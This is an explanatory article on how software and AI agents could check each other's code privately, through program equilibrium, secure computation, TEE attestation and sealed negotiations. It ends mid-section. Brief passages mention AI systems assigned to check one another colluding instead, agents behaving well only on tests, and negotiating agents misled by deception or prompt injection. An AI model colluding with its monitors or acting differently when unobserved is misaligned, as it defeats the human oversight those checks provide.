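# Checking another agent's source code without seeing it, by sealed environments or encrypted computation

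## Why would two agents check each other's code, and why would they hide it?

In game theory, an agent is anything that chooses between actions to achieve some goal, such as a person, a company, a trading program, or an AI system. An agent about to deal with another seldom knows how the other will behave. Software agents, unlike people, could let each other examine their source code before making any commitment. Source code here means the full description of how an agent decides, which for a neural network includes the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. But the code may also reveal the lowest price the agent would accept, or the point at which it would give way under pressure, and the other agent could exploit that information.

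Two kinds of design try to give agents evidence about each other's code without exposing it. In the first, both programs go into a sealed environment, where secrets can be examined but only an agreed output may leave. A specially built processor can enforce the seal. In the second, the agents compute on encrypted data, or on data split into pieces that are meaningless on their own, so that no machine ever holds the secrets in readable form. In both, a program called the validator tests source code for a stated property and releases a verdict, usually a single bit for yes or no.

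### Cooperation between programs that read each other

The standard case for openness starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. In the version that *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) uses, mutual cooperation pays 2 to each player, and a player who switches to defection gains 1 and destroys 2 of the other's payoff. That fixes the whole table, with A's payoff first:

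| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns one more by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. The players meet only once, so neither can threaten to retaliate in a later round.

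In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has each player submit a program instead of choosing an action directly. A computer runs both programs, and each can read the other. He took the idea from John von Neumann's early account of the computer, in which a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can open and compare. His program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

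If both players submit this program, the two texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player earns 2. If A submits anything else, B's program finds a mismatch and defects, so A's payoff comes from the right-hand column of the table and is 0 or 1 instead of 2. A can't earn 3, because that requires defecting while B cooperates, and B's program cooperates only with a copy of itself. The same reasoning holds for B. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the moves are programs.

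Comparing texts also avoids a circular dependency. If each side promised to cooperate provided the other would, each program would seem to need the other's answer before it could give its own. Tennenholtz's program doesn't have to predict anything. It does need its own text for the comparison, but *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) points out that programmers know how to write programs that reproduce their own source code.

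Tennenholtz also proved that, in any game, program equilibria can produce every achievable set of payoffs in which each player gets at least the least the others could hold it to by punishing it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1, so two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Reading each other's code makes cooperation stable once both players have settled on it, but the result doesn't explain how they come to do so.

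The one-line program is also brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* gives the example of adding a comment, a note that doesn't affect what the program does, to one copy. The texts then differ, so both programs defect. Agents from two different developers would never match. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) instead built programs that search for a proof that the other will cooperate. These programs can cooperate even when their texts differ.

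In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study when seeing something of the other agent's program is no better than seeing nothing. A player has what they call undetectable deviations if it can always swap its program for another that takes any action it likes and looks the same to the opponent. They prove that when both players have undetectable deviations, the possible outcomes (leaving aside players who randomise over programs) are exactly the pure equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. B's program can reward or punish A only on the basis of what it observes, so if it can't distinguish an A that cooperates from one that defects, it must treat them the same, and A gains the extra 1 by defecting.

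This is why agents would want to examine code rather than rely on promises. Tests on sample inputs are also not enough, because A can behave well on every test and differently elsewhere, unless it cannot tell a test from the real encounter. In Prisoner's Dilemma experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, greater transparency increased how much cooperation could be sustained in equilibrium. It also increased how much cooperation emerged in a simulated population where better-scoring programs spread. The researchers see this as a danger as well as an opportunity, because the cooperation they have in mind is collusion between AI systems that people have assigned to check one another.

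Their theorem does not rule out cooperation between agents that see much less than each other's full code. Suppose each agent receives one true bit about the other's program, a yes if that program would cooperate on receiving a yes and a no otherwise. If both submit the program "cooperate on yes, defect on no", each receives a yes and cooperates. If A switches to another program that would cooperate on yes, both still cooperate and A still earns 2. If A switches to one that would defect on yes, B receives a no and defects, so A earns at most 1. One reliable bit in each direction can therefore sustain cooperation as well as the full source code can, and every design that releases only a verdict depends on this possibility.

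### What an agent loses by opening its code

The strongest argument for secrecy concerns threats. Refusing to give in to them is generally a good policy, because even though a refusal may harm the agent at the time, a reputation for refusing attracts fewer threats. But hardly anyone should refuse every threat. A person who would rightly refuse £100 to a petty blackmailer should pay it to one who could plausibly destroy a city. This exception does little harm in the long run, because enormous threats are difficult or expensive to prepare and few agents will ever face one. A sensible agent therefore has a capitulation threshold, a size of threat above which it would give in.

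The agent does best if everyone believes this threshold is infinite when it is not. It then attracts no threats, but can still yield if a gigantic one arrives anyway. Publishing its source code would reveal the real threshold. Suppose an agent gives in to any threat of damage above 1,000 units, and bigger threats take more resources to prepare. An extortionist who doesn't know the threshold risks making a threat that is too small to work, or so large that it takes more resources than it brings in. One who has read the code prepares a threat of 1,001 units. That single threat is enough, so the victim has no chance to rebuild its reputation first.

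The amount of computing an agent does before it acts is sensitive for a similar reason. Decision theorists describe ideal rules, some of which would resist extortion altogether, but a real agent can only approximate such a rule. It computes for some number of steps, N, and then acts on the best answer it has. An opponent who knows N can construct a situation just complicated enough to push the agent into a mistake. Other details would probably matter too, since attackers have often exploited facts about computer systems that the designers thought harmless, so a cautious agent would keep all of its source code secret.

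Economists object that if agents could prove how high their thresholds were, those with the highest would gain by doing so. Others would then infer that a silent agent had a lower threshold, so the agents with the highest remaining thresholds would want to prove theirs too, and so on until silence protected nobody, a process called unraveling. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, review the conditions under which unraveling fails, such as when proof is costly or the other side doesn't know whether an agent can supply it. They also work through a case in which an agent cannot prove one fact without exposing another.

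In that case, country 1 proposes a division of disputed territory to country 2, and a refusal means war. Country 1 does not know whether country 2's army is weak or strong. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places. A surprise attack on the weak point would benefit country 1, but an attack on the wrong place would hurt it more than a correct attack would help, so at even odds it attacks neither. Country 2 could let inspectors assess its army, but they would also learn where the weak point is, so a strong country 2 keeps them out. If country 1 initially thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, the strong country goes to war in the model's only equilibrium.

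As a remedy, DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure, in which an agent reveals its private information only to a counterpart whose own program commits it to disclose in return and to act as agreed. They prove that such commitments can support any efficient outcome. However, the other side still receives the information. An inspector who could report only "strong" would remove country 2's reason for refusing, since no one would learn where the weak point lay. The objection would still partly apply, because if agents routinely let validators test their thresholds, the others could infer something from an agent's refusal.

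### The incorruptible third party

A perfect inspector would be a third party that no one could bribe, deceive or break into. Both agents would privately give it their programs, and it would run the validator, announce the verdict and forget everything else. More formally, A holds a secret x, B holds a secret y, and both receive F(x, y), where F is a function they agreed on beforehand. (F may also give each side a different answer.) Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek (2018), in *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation*, call this arrangement the ideal world. They acknowledge that it is imaginary and use it as the benchmark for protocols that work without such a party.

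The benchmark guarantees privacy, meaning that each agent learns only the verdict and whatever it can deduce from the verdict and its own input. It also guarantees correctness, meaning that the announced verdict is F(x, y). The inputs are independent because each agent submits its own before learning anything about the other's. Privacy alone does not guarantee independence. Evans and colleagues give the example of a sealed-bid auction, where a badly designed protocol can hide a bid of n dollars but still let a rival bid n + 1 without knowing n. Finally, either both agents learn the verdict or neither does, which cryptographers call fairness.

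A list of this kind could always omit something, so the formal definition of security compares the real protocol with an ideal world instead. A protocol is secure if anything an attacker can achieve against it could also be achieved by some attacker in the ideal world. To prove this for privacy, cryptographers construct a simulator, a program that receives only the attacker's own input and output and must produce a fake record of the protocol's messages that no feasible computation can tell from a real one. If it can, the attacker learns nothing from the real messages beyond the verdict.

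Real two-party protocols usually don't guarantee fairness. One party learns the result first and can then refuse to send the last message. Evans and colleagues note that for some functions no protocol can prevent this. The usual substitute is "security with abort", which guarantees privacy and correctness but lets a cheater see the output and deny it to the honest party.

Even the perfect third party cannot tell whether an agent has handed over the program it will actually run. It also cannot stop its verdict from revealing private information. If two people learn only the average of their salaries, each can work out what the other earns, even if the calculation kept both salaries secret. Similarly, a validator that reported whether an agent's capitulation threshold was below 1,000 would harm that agent by revealing a single bit.

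The third party also needs data to compute on, which matters when agents are said to compare their "values". Values can be numbers. A seller has a reserve price, the least it would accept, and F might test whether the buyer's limit is at least as high. But the word can also mean an agent's goals, and someone has to write those down as data, for example as a list of outcomes with a score for each, before any of these methods applies. A neural network's weights are already data, but they contain no readable statement of its goals. A validator would have to infer them from the weights or from the network's behavior.

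### Dishonest parties and the tools against them

Cryptographers classify attackers by what they are prepared to do. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but keeps every message it receives and tries to learn from them. A malicious party may deviate in any way, for example by sending malformed messages, choosing its input to do harm, or stopping halfway. Evans and colleagues give two reasons for studying semi-honest parties. Protocols that withstand them often serve as the basis for stronger ones, and the model fits participants who behave honestly now but whose stored records an attacker might later obtain. Proofs that assume semi-honest parties give limited assurance to agents that fear extortion by each other, because an agent ready to exploit a partner's threshold has little reason to follow the protocol.

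One of the standard tools used in both families of design is the hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash or digest. According to the US standards institute NIST's page *Hash Functions*, it should be computationally infeasible to find two inputs with the same hash, or to find an input that produces a given hash. Any change to a file, even an added comment, almost certainly changes the digest. Two agents could therefore carry out Tennenholtz's comparison by exchanging digests instead of programs, but a digest is no evidence that its sender will run the program it was computed from.

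In public-key encryption, the owner of a pair of keys publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. Normally the owner must decrypt a message before computing anything with it, but fully homomorphic encryption allows computation on the message while it is still encrypted.

Digital signatures also use a key pair. The signer applies the private key to a message's digest, and anyone with the public key can check the result. If someone alters the message afterwards, the digest changes and, as NIST notes in its Secure Hash Standard, the check fails. A signature shows who issued a message and that it has not changed since, which is useful when a verdict has to be relayed by the agent it concerns.

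A commitment lets a sender fix a value now and reveal it later, like a sealed envelope. Until then, the receiver learns nothing about the value (the commitment is hiding), and the sender cannot change it (the commitment is binding). Evans and colleagues give a simple construction from a hash function H. To commit to x, the sender picks a long random number r, joins it to x and publishes H(x‖r). To open the commitment, the sender announces x and r, and the receiver recomputes the hash to check that it matches. The random number is essential because without it, the receiver could quickly find a reserve price in whole pounds between 1 and 10,000 by hashing all 10,000 possibilities.

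If both agents commit to their values before either reveals its own, neither can adapt its value to the other's. But the second agent to reveal has already seen the other's value and can still quit.

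## How does a sealed environment let each agent inspect the other?

A commitment keeps a secret fixed, but opening it reveals the secret, whereas a sealed environment never releases it. The seal doesn't require any particular hardware, and the idea is easiest to understand with hardware left out.

### Copies in a safe

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) imagines an economy of "ems", human brains scanned and run as software. Ems do most of their work through "spurs", copies of themselves that end or retire after a short task. Suppose one em knows something that would persuade another but can't safely reveal it. Each puts a spur into a "safe" that outputs only a single bit. Inside, the first em's spur explains everything, and the second em's spur decides whether it is convinced. If it is, the second em learns from the bit that, in Hanson's words, "you'd agree with me if I could tell you what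 I know". Hanson also suggests that police spurs could study private information and report only violations of the law.

Software agents could use a safe to examine each other's source code. The safe starts a copy of each agent and gives it the other's code and the contract that the agents are considering. The copies read for a few hours, and each may then send its original one report, chosen from "enter", "do not enter" and "maybe". Afterwards the safe deletes both copies and everything they have learned. A choice among three reports carries at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits, compared with the single bit from Hanson's safe.

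Because the copy of B acts as B's validator, nobody has to write down a definition of trustworthiness. The copy can consider anything that B would. But it also contains all of B's secrets, so B can't let A read it, and A can't see what it is testing for. The agents could instead use a short validator program that both have read, though they would lose the copy's judgment.

In either version, if a copy of B left the safe remembering A's capitulation threshold, it would do as much harm as publishing A's code. The agents therefore need a reason to believe the safe is sealed.

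### A sealed server at the supplier's site

Software companies have a one-sided version of this problem. A supplier sells a component as an executable, the form a machine runs, and keeps the source code private. Before relying on the component, the customer wants a verification tool to examine that source code.

In *Verification Across Intellectual Property Boundaries*, Chaki, Schallhart and Veith propose a server that works for the customer but never leaves the supplier's control. They first presented the idea in 2007 and call the server an "amanat", after the noble prisoners whom one side of a contract once held hostage. The customer gives the server a private signing key, and the supplier receives the matching public key. The supplier then sends in the source code, and the server runs an agreed verifier and compiler on it to produce an executable, a detailed log for the supplier and a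 short log for the customer. The server also signs a certificate showing that the executable and the short log came from the same source code.

Everything goes to the supplier first. The tools are deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same input, so the supplier can run them again and compare the results. If the results match and the short log reveals nothing unexpected, the supplier forwards the executable, the short log and the certificate to the customer.

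A signature could leak information. Signing uses random numbers, and a dishonest server could choose numbers that encode part of the source code. The protocol therefore lets the supplier check that the server chose the numbers before it received the code. The supplier can also delay messages so that their timing can't leak information.

The customer gets the executable and the verdict. The supplier gets the detailed log, which may include examples of how the program fails, but doesn't learn the customer's private key. The supplier can suppress an unfavorable verdict, but the customer would then have no certificate.

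Chaki and colleagues rejected secure computation as impractical because it would require converting much of the verification software into a circuit of elementary logical operations. Their server can instead run existing tools unchanged. It can also certify a design summary that the supplier is willing to share, or measure how much two versions of a program differ.

The weakness is that the customer's key sits in a machine at the supplier's site, and a supplier that extracted it could certify anything. Chaki and colleagues suggest either a sealed box that the customer checks regularly or a third party that hosts the server while the supplier filters the server's communications. Either might work between companies with a long relationship, but two agents that meet online for an hour can't send someone to inspect a box. To check each other, both agents would also have to give the box a signing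 key, and the box could then sign anything in either agent's name.

### How a processor enforces the seal

On an ordinary cloud server, the hypervisor, the software that runs customers' virtual machines, can read and change everything in their memory. A trusted execution environment removes that access. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains the version built into AMD's server processors, which seals off an entire virtual machine and treats the hypervisor as an attacker.

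A small security processor on the same chip generates a random encryption key for each virtual machine and never exposes it to the hypervisor. Data is readable inside the chip, but circuits at the chip's boundary encrypt it on the way to the memory modules and decrypt it on the way back. A hypervisor that reads the virtual machine's memory therefore gets only ciphertext. Whenever the virtual machine pauses, the hardware also encrypts the contents of its registers, which hold the values in use at that moment.

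Encryption alone doesn't prevent tampering. The hypervisor maps each address the virtual machine uses to a physical page of memory, so it could substitute an old copy of a page without being able to read it. Suppose the environment lets B ask one question about A's code, then records in memory that it has answered. A host working for B could restore the copy of the page from before the answer was recorded and ask another question.

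SEV-SNP guards against this with a table that has an entry for every 4-kilobyte page of physical memory. Each entry records which virtual machine owns the page, the address where the page belongs, and whether the virtual machine has accepted it there. The hardware stops the hypervisor from writing to a virtual machine's pages. If the hypervisor assigns a different page to the address, the hardware marks the new page as not yet accepted, and the next attempt to read it causes a fault. The virtual machine therefore either reads what it last wrote or gets an error. If the error is for an address it had already accepted, the virtual machine should shut down.

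These protections cover only main memory, so the program has to encrypt anything it sends over a network or writes to a disk. The processor also cannot force the host to keep the machine running. Asad and colleagues also list what users must trust, including AMD and the company that physically holds the machine. Researchers have broken some of these protections, as a later section explains.

### How a distant agent checks the seal

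An agent elsewhere on the network can't observe the processor directly, so before it sends any secrets, it needs evidence that they will go to a genuine TEE running the agreed validators rather than to an ordinary program that imitates one.

Part of the evidence is the measurement. As the host loads the virtual machine page by page, the security processor updates a digest:

new digest = H(old digest, H(page contents), address, page type, permissions)

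Here H is the hash function SHA-384. Each digest incorporates the one before it, so the final value depends on the contents of the measured pages, where each page goes and the order of loading. The measurement normally covers the firmware, the core of the operating system, its start-up files and the processor's initial state. It doesn't cover anything that arrives after launch.

The agent also needs to know that a real AMD chip produced the measurement. Each chip derives a signing key from secrets placed in it at the factory and from its firmware version. AMD's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, which signs a certificate for the chip's key. The chip uses its key to sign an attestation report of about one kilobyte, which contains the measurement. An agent that already knows AMD's public root key can check each signature. A firmware update changes the chip's key, so the agent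 can also refuse reports signed under firmware with known flaws.

The report leaves 64 bytes for data that the virtual machine supplies. If the agent sends a fresh random number and finds it in the report, the host can't be replaying an old report. The virtual machine can also use the space for the hash of a public key, so neither agent has to give the environment its signing key.

When it starts, the environment generates a key pair and keeps the private key in sealed memory. It puts a hash of the public key into the attestation report. Anyone who checks the report knows that the key came from the measured program, and can use it to verify the program's signed verdicts. If A and B want to prove their identities to the environment, they can sign their messages on their own machines, and the environment needs only their public keys. A thief who stole the environment's private key could forge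 its verdicts, but couldn't sign a contract in the name of A or B.

*Trusted And Confidential Program Analysis* (Liu, Antonino and colleagues, 2021) points out that the TEE calculates the measurement itself but passes on the extra data without checking it. The key is therefore only as trustworthy as the measured code that submitted it to the processor for certification.

The agent now compares the root key with its own stored copy of AMD's key, because an attacker on the network could replace a downloaded copy. It also makes sure that AMD has not revoked the chip's certificate, that the firmware is recent enough and that the virtual machine is not in debugging mode. Finally, it checks the random number, the hash of the environment's public key and the measurement.

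The agent has to work out the expected measurement in advance from the software that the host is supposed to load. This requires builds that are identical down to the last byte. If a compiler inserts the current time into a program, the measurement changes even though the program behaves the same.

A matching measurement identifies the program but doesn't show that it is safe. Asad and colleagues note that attestation will accurately report the measurement of software even if it has a backdoor. The agents therefore need to examine the environment's code beforehand. They can keep their own programs secret because the code that receives those programs is open to inspection.

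### The full exchange between two agents

With these parts, A and B can check each other as follows:

1. They agree on two validators, one for A's code and one for B's, and on the only outputs that may leave, such as one bit for each agent. They also set a time limit. Each builds the environment from source code that both have read and calculates the expected measurement.
2. A host starts the environment in a TEE, and the environment generates its key pair. The host may be A, B or somebody else.
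3. Each agent sends a fresh random number, receives an attestation report and checks it. An agent that finds a fault can leave without having revealed any of its code.
4. Each agent agrees on an encryption key with the environment through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a method for creating a shared secret over a line that others can read. The environment signs its part of the exchange so that the host can't impersonate it. The agents then send their encrypted source code, and the environment waits until it has both programs.
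5. The environment decrypts the programs and runs the validators on them.
6. It checks that the outputs have the agreed format, signs them and releases them at a time fixed in advance, so that the length of the test gives nothing away.
7. It erases both programs and shuts down.

The agents' programs arrive after launch, so the measurement doesn't cover them, and A can check it without knowing anything about B's code. Because a "yes" alone doesn't identify the program that passed, the environment should sign the verdict together with a hash of the code it examined, so that A can't later attach the verdict to a different program. It should also add a long random number to the code before hashing, as in a commitment, so that B can't identify A's program by hashing likely candidates.

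Ensuring that both agents get their verdicts is harder. All messages pass through the host, so if B is the host, it can deliver its own verdict and drop A's. A neutral host makes this less likely, but the hardware can't prevent it, because whoever controls the power can stop the machine at any time.

Deletion depends partly on the software and partly on the processor. The agents can read the environment's code to confirm that it never writes their programs to disk and that it erases them at the end. The host may have copied encrypted pages of memory, but it never had the key to read them. It may also have recorded the encrypted messages in which the agents sent their code, but it can't read those either, as long as the environment kept its Diffie-Hellman secrets in sealed memory and erased them too.

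### Certifying software that the buyer can't read

Liu and colleagues built a system that carries out most of these steps for one side. In their example, Alice wants to sell software to Bob without showing him its source code. Bob hosts the TEE himself, but even as the machine's operator he can't read what is inside.

Alice and Bob agree on an analysis tool, a compiler and a list of properties the software must have. All three affect the measurement, so a regulator with a list of approved tools could confirm that the environment used one of them. After checking the attestation, Alice sends the environment her encrypted source code and the executable she wants to sell. The environment analyzes the source code, compiles it and compares the result with Alice's executable. It then signs a certificate containing a hash of the source code, the executable and the results. Alice sends this certificate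 and the attestation certificates to Bob, who checks the whole chain.

Bob receives the executable but not the source code. He also learns whether the source code has the agreed properties and whether the executable came from it. Alice may receive a fuller report, but Liu and colleagues warn that she may need to withhold parts of it from Bob, because an example of how the program fails can expose details of the source code.

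Bob also has an assurance that agents usually lack, because he receives the program that the environment examined and runs it himself.

Some analysis tools check only a random sample of the states a program can reach, and return "unknown" if they find no violation. If the rules treated "unknown" as a pass, Alice could keep submitting a faulty program until the tool missed the fault. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest that Bob may need to know that someone he trusts started the analysis. The exchange between A and B has a similar safeguard if the verdict includes the random number B sent, because A then can't get a valid verdict from a run that didn't involve B.

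Their prototype, TCWASM, analyzes programs in WebAssembly, a compact format for executable code. It uses symbolic execution, which traces a program's possible paths with symbols in place of actual inputs and finds the inputs that lead down each path with a solver. The researchers tested 33 files ranging from 2 to 840 kilobytes. On average, the analysis took 139.3% more time and used 54.8% more memory in the TEE than outside it, and the extra time ranged from 7.7% to 367.5%. Analyzing one image decoder took about 30 minutes in the TEE and 9 minutes outside.

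These figures reflect more than the effect of the sealed environment. The TEE runs used an AMD processor in Google's cloud, while the other runs used an Intel processor, so some of the difference may come from the machines. The solver also had a time limit. When the slower runs reached it, they abandoned some paths and went on to others, which added work that the faster runs didn't have to do. The tests didn't look for particular kinds of bugs, so they don't show how often the verdicts would be right. The AMD machine used SEV-ES, an earlier design that, according to Asad and colleagues, does not protect against swapped or replayed memory pages.

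### Running a secret program on someone else's secrets

A hospital might let a pharmaceutical company search its patient records for drug trial candidates. The company wants to keep its search program secret, and the hospital wants to be sure the program won't copy the records. Ordinary attestation doesn't help, because the hospital can't judge a measurement without knowing which program it belongs to.

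*Confidential Attestation* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2020) solves this with a public program that checks the private one. The public program runs in an enclave, the kind of sealed environment that Intel's SGX provides. The hospital and the company both attest this checker, then the hospital sends it the records and the company sends it the search program. The checker tests whether the search program follows an agreed security policy, and runs it on the records only if it does.

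Analyzing an arbitrary program inside the enclave would take a large, complicated tool that both sides would have to trust, so the company's compiler does the difficult part outside. It inserts a test before each operation that could leak data or corrupt the program. Before each write to memory, for example, a test makes sure that the address lies inside the enclave. The compiler also lists the places the program may jump to. The checker, which has about 2,000 lines of code, only has to follow the program's paths and confirm that every test is present and correct. It rejects the program if a test is missing, so neither side has to trust the compiler. The researchers rejected formal proofs of compliance partly because such proofs can be a thousand times as long as the program.

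The hospital learns that the program obeys the policy but doesn't see the code. The company doesn't see the records, but it receives the search results, so the hospital also needs a policy that limits how much information the results contain. In another arrangement, the program's owner runs a service, such as photo labeling, and the customer who supplied the data receives the results. A third party could also host the enclave for both sides.

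Enforcing all the policies slowed the test programs by about 20% on average, or about 10% without the protections against side channels (indirect signals such as timing). SGX at that time reserved only 128 megabytes of protected memory on each processor. Larger programs could run by moving data in and out of this memory, but that slowed them considerably, which would have been a serious obstacle for an agent built on a large neural network. AMD's design avoids this limit by sealing a whole virtual machine.

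A public checker would make it less risky for A to admit a secret validator, such as a copy of B. A could confirm, without reading the copy's code, that the copy can write only to the agreed output. But the checker doesn't examine what that output means, so the copy could use its one bit to report on A's capitulation threshold instead of on whether A will cooperate.

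## What happens when AI agents bargain inside a sealed environment?

A sealed environment can host a whole negotiation as well as a test. If each side sends in an AI agent that can read and argue, the two agents can examine each other's secrets and settle terms before any information leaves the environment. The most detailed proposal concerns the sale of inventions. An inventor has much the same problem as an agent that wants others to trust it but can't safely let them read its code.

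### The disclosure paradox

A buyer can't tell what an idea is worth without seeing it, but after seeing it no longer needs to pay. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) traces this paradox to the economists Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962). Patents and non-disclosure agreements help only after someone has misused the idea, and the inventor then has to find out, gather evidence and sue. Many inventors keep quiet instead. The paper cites a study of 1,600 start-ups by Dushnitsky and Shaver (2009), who concluded that many investments never happen because the founder may fear imitation.

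In the model that Stephenson and colleagues build, an idea has a value v between 0 and 1. Every value is equally likely, and only the seller knows the true one. The seller discloses a part of the idea worth d. Any part it keeps is worth only a fraction a of its full value, because the seller must develop it without the buyer's money. Once the buyer has seen the disclosed part, it can pay a price P or simply take it:

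| | Seller gets | Buyer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | P + a(v − d) | d − P |
| Buyer takes it without paying | a(v − d) | d |

The buyer saves P by not paying, whatever the seller has disclosed. The seller expects this and discloses nothing, so it keeps av and the buyer gets 0. Economists call this hold-up. Suppose a is 0.4 and the idea is worth 0.8. The seller gets 0.32 by staying silent and 0 by disclosing everything, in which case the buyer gets 0.8. The seller therefore stays silent, and the other 0.48 of the idea's potential value is lost.

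### Disclosure that depends on a deal

Stephenson and colleagues remove the buyer's second option by moving the negotiation into a TEE:

1. The seller learns the value of its idea.
2. Both sides decide whether to send agents into the TEE. If either refuses, they are back in the hold-up problem.
3. The buyer gives its agent a budget. The seller gives its agent the idea, or as much of it as it is willing to risk.
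4. Inside, the seller's agent shows the idea to the buyer's agent. They bargain over a price, and each then chooses to accept or exit.
5. If both accept, the TEE releases the idea to the buyer and the payment to the seller. If either exits, or time runs out, the TEE deletes everything.

Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents reach the Nash bargaining solution, in which each side gets what it would have had without a deal plus half the gain from making one. Without a deal, the disclosed part is worth ad to the seller and nothing to the buyer, so the gain is d − ad. The seller therefore receives ad + (d − ad)/2, or (1 + a)/2 of the disclosed value. In the example, the seller's share is 0.7, so the price is 0.56 and the buyer keeps 0.24. Each side is 0.24 better off than if the seller had disclosed nothing. The seller earns more the more it discloses, and full disclosure is the only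 equilibrium if the TEE is secure.

The equal split is less certain than the rest. Stephenson and colleagues note that a buyer might give its agent a small budget so that it can pay sellers with poor alternatives less than half of the gain, though it would lose its deals with the other sellers. One remedy they suggest is to let both sides inspect the budget first.

The mechanism works only if the buyer's agent forgets the invention. Game theorists usually assume that players remember everything they have observed. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) treats forgetting as something a player can commit to. A human adviser can't prove that she has forgotten an invention, and a program could keep a hidden copy, so a promise to forget is credible only if some technology limits what the program can keep. A TEE that holds the buyer's agent and controls its only output channel could do this.

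Two agents that want to check each other could follow the same steps with source code in place of the invention. Step 5 would change, because the TEE needs to release only a contract, so the code would stay inside even if they agreed. However, erasure protects A only after the session. If B's agent has read A's capitulation threshold, it can immediately demand harsher terms, and those terms leave the TEE in the contract. The inventor doesn't face this problem in the model, where the buyer's agent always settles for an equal split of the gain.

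Stephenson and colleagues also explain why they prefer an agent that sees everything to a proof of particular properties. A buyer who expects a forklift might ask for proof that a machine can lift 10,000 pounds on little gasoline, and find that it has bought an elephant. An agent that can see the elephant knows what else to ask. Any validator that tests for a single property has the same weakness as the proof.

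### How valuable a secret can the operators hold?

All of this assumes that nobody breaks into the TEE. The next section covers how attackers have done so. Stephenson and colleagues ask when the companies that run the machines would profit from breaking in. They propose splitting the secret among TEEs from different operators, so that any k of the TEEs can reconstruct it but k − 1 shares reveal nothing about it.

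Suppose k operators conspire to steal a secret of value v. Each breach has an independent chance p of detection. The chance that all k go unnoticed is (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance that someone notices at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If they succeed, each operator gets v/k. If they are caught, each pays a penalty C. The conspiracy doesn't pay when

(1 − p)ᵏ × v/k ≤ (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) × C

which means that the secret is safe up to the value

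v = kC × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) / (1 − p)ᵏ

Stephenson and colleagues' February 2025 text uses pᵏ as the chance of detection in this condition. That is the chance of detecting every breach, and it would make a larger conspiracy safer for its members. But the limit they give is the one above, which follows from 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so the slip doesn't affect the result.

With p = 0.2, k = 3 and C = 0.1, the three operators go unnoticed with probability 0.512, and the limit is 0.286. The seller of an idea worth 0.8 would then disclose only a part worth 0.286, sell it for 0.200, and keep the rest, which is worth 0.206 to the seller. The total of 0.406 is more than the 0.32 the seller gets by disclosing nothing, but less than the 0.56 it would get by selling the whole idea. If reconstruction took five operators, the limit would rise to 1.03, more than any idea in the model is worth.

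Partial disclosure works only if the seller can divide the secret into parts that each have their own value. Some inventions may be divisible this way, but half of an agent's source code may reveal very little about how the agent makes decisions.

Stephenson and colleagues also work through an example with five cloud providers, any three of which could reconstruct the secret, and a 0.5% chance of detecting each breach. They assume that a provider that is caught loses all future profit from its TEE business. They value that loss at about $7.5 billion per provider, based on a market with annual revenue of $15 billion, a 25% profit margin and a 10% discount rate. The resulting limit is about $1 billion, but this also assumes that conspiracies become disproportionately easier to detect as they grow. If detections are independent, as in the formula above, the same figures give about $340 million.

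They describe their assumptions as "somewhat ad hoc". The calculation also covers only operators who weigh profit against punishment. A government that wanted an agent's source code might not care about lost cloud revenue, and an outside attacker has no TEE business to lose.

### When the agents make mistakes

So far the buyer's agent has always paid the right price. Stephenson and colleagues next add a random error to its offer, equally likely to be anything from −E to +E. If the offer is too low, the seller's agent rejects it, so half of all deals fail, but the seller never accepts less than its share. If the offer is too high, the budget limits how much the buyer can overpay. They set the budget at the price of the most valuable possible idea.

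When the seller's share is 0.6, the buyer still profits on average despite errors of up to 0.4 without a budget limit, and up to 0.6 with one. The limit helps less when the seller has a stronger position. At the example's share of 0.7, the buyer still profits on average with errors of up to 0.3 without a limit, and up to about 0.36 with one.

Stephenson and colleagues also find that a buyer can tolerate errors slightly larger than the full value of the best idea, but only if the seller's share is below 6/11, or about 0.545. By their formula for the share, such sellers could realize less than 1/11 of the idea's value on their own, so the result applies only to sellers with almost no alternative to a deal.

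The errors in the model are also random and average out to zero. A seller's agent that wrote text to mislead the buyer's agent would cause errors in one direction only. The budget would still cap the buyer's loss on each deal, but the buyer could spend all of it on a worthless idea. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism depends on agents that can judge an invention well enough.

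Besides paying the wrong price, an agent can fail its owner by violating the owner's limits on privacy and consent. The benchmark *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests whether negotiating agents respect those limits against a scripted opponent whose tactics include deception and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that the agent reads). Its main conclusion is that reaching an agreement doesn't show that an agent represented its owner faithfully. This matters more in a sealed environment, because the owner can't read the transcript afterwards.

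### Does a language model know when it can speak freely?

The mechanism also fails if the seller's agent is too cautious to disclose anything. A language model performs the same computation inside a TEE as on an ordinary server, so its only evidence of where it is running is its input.

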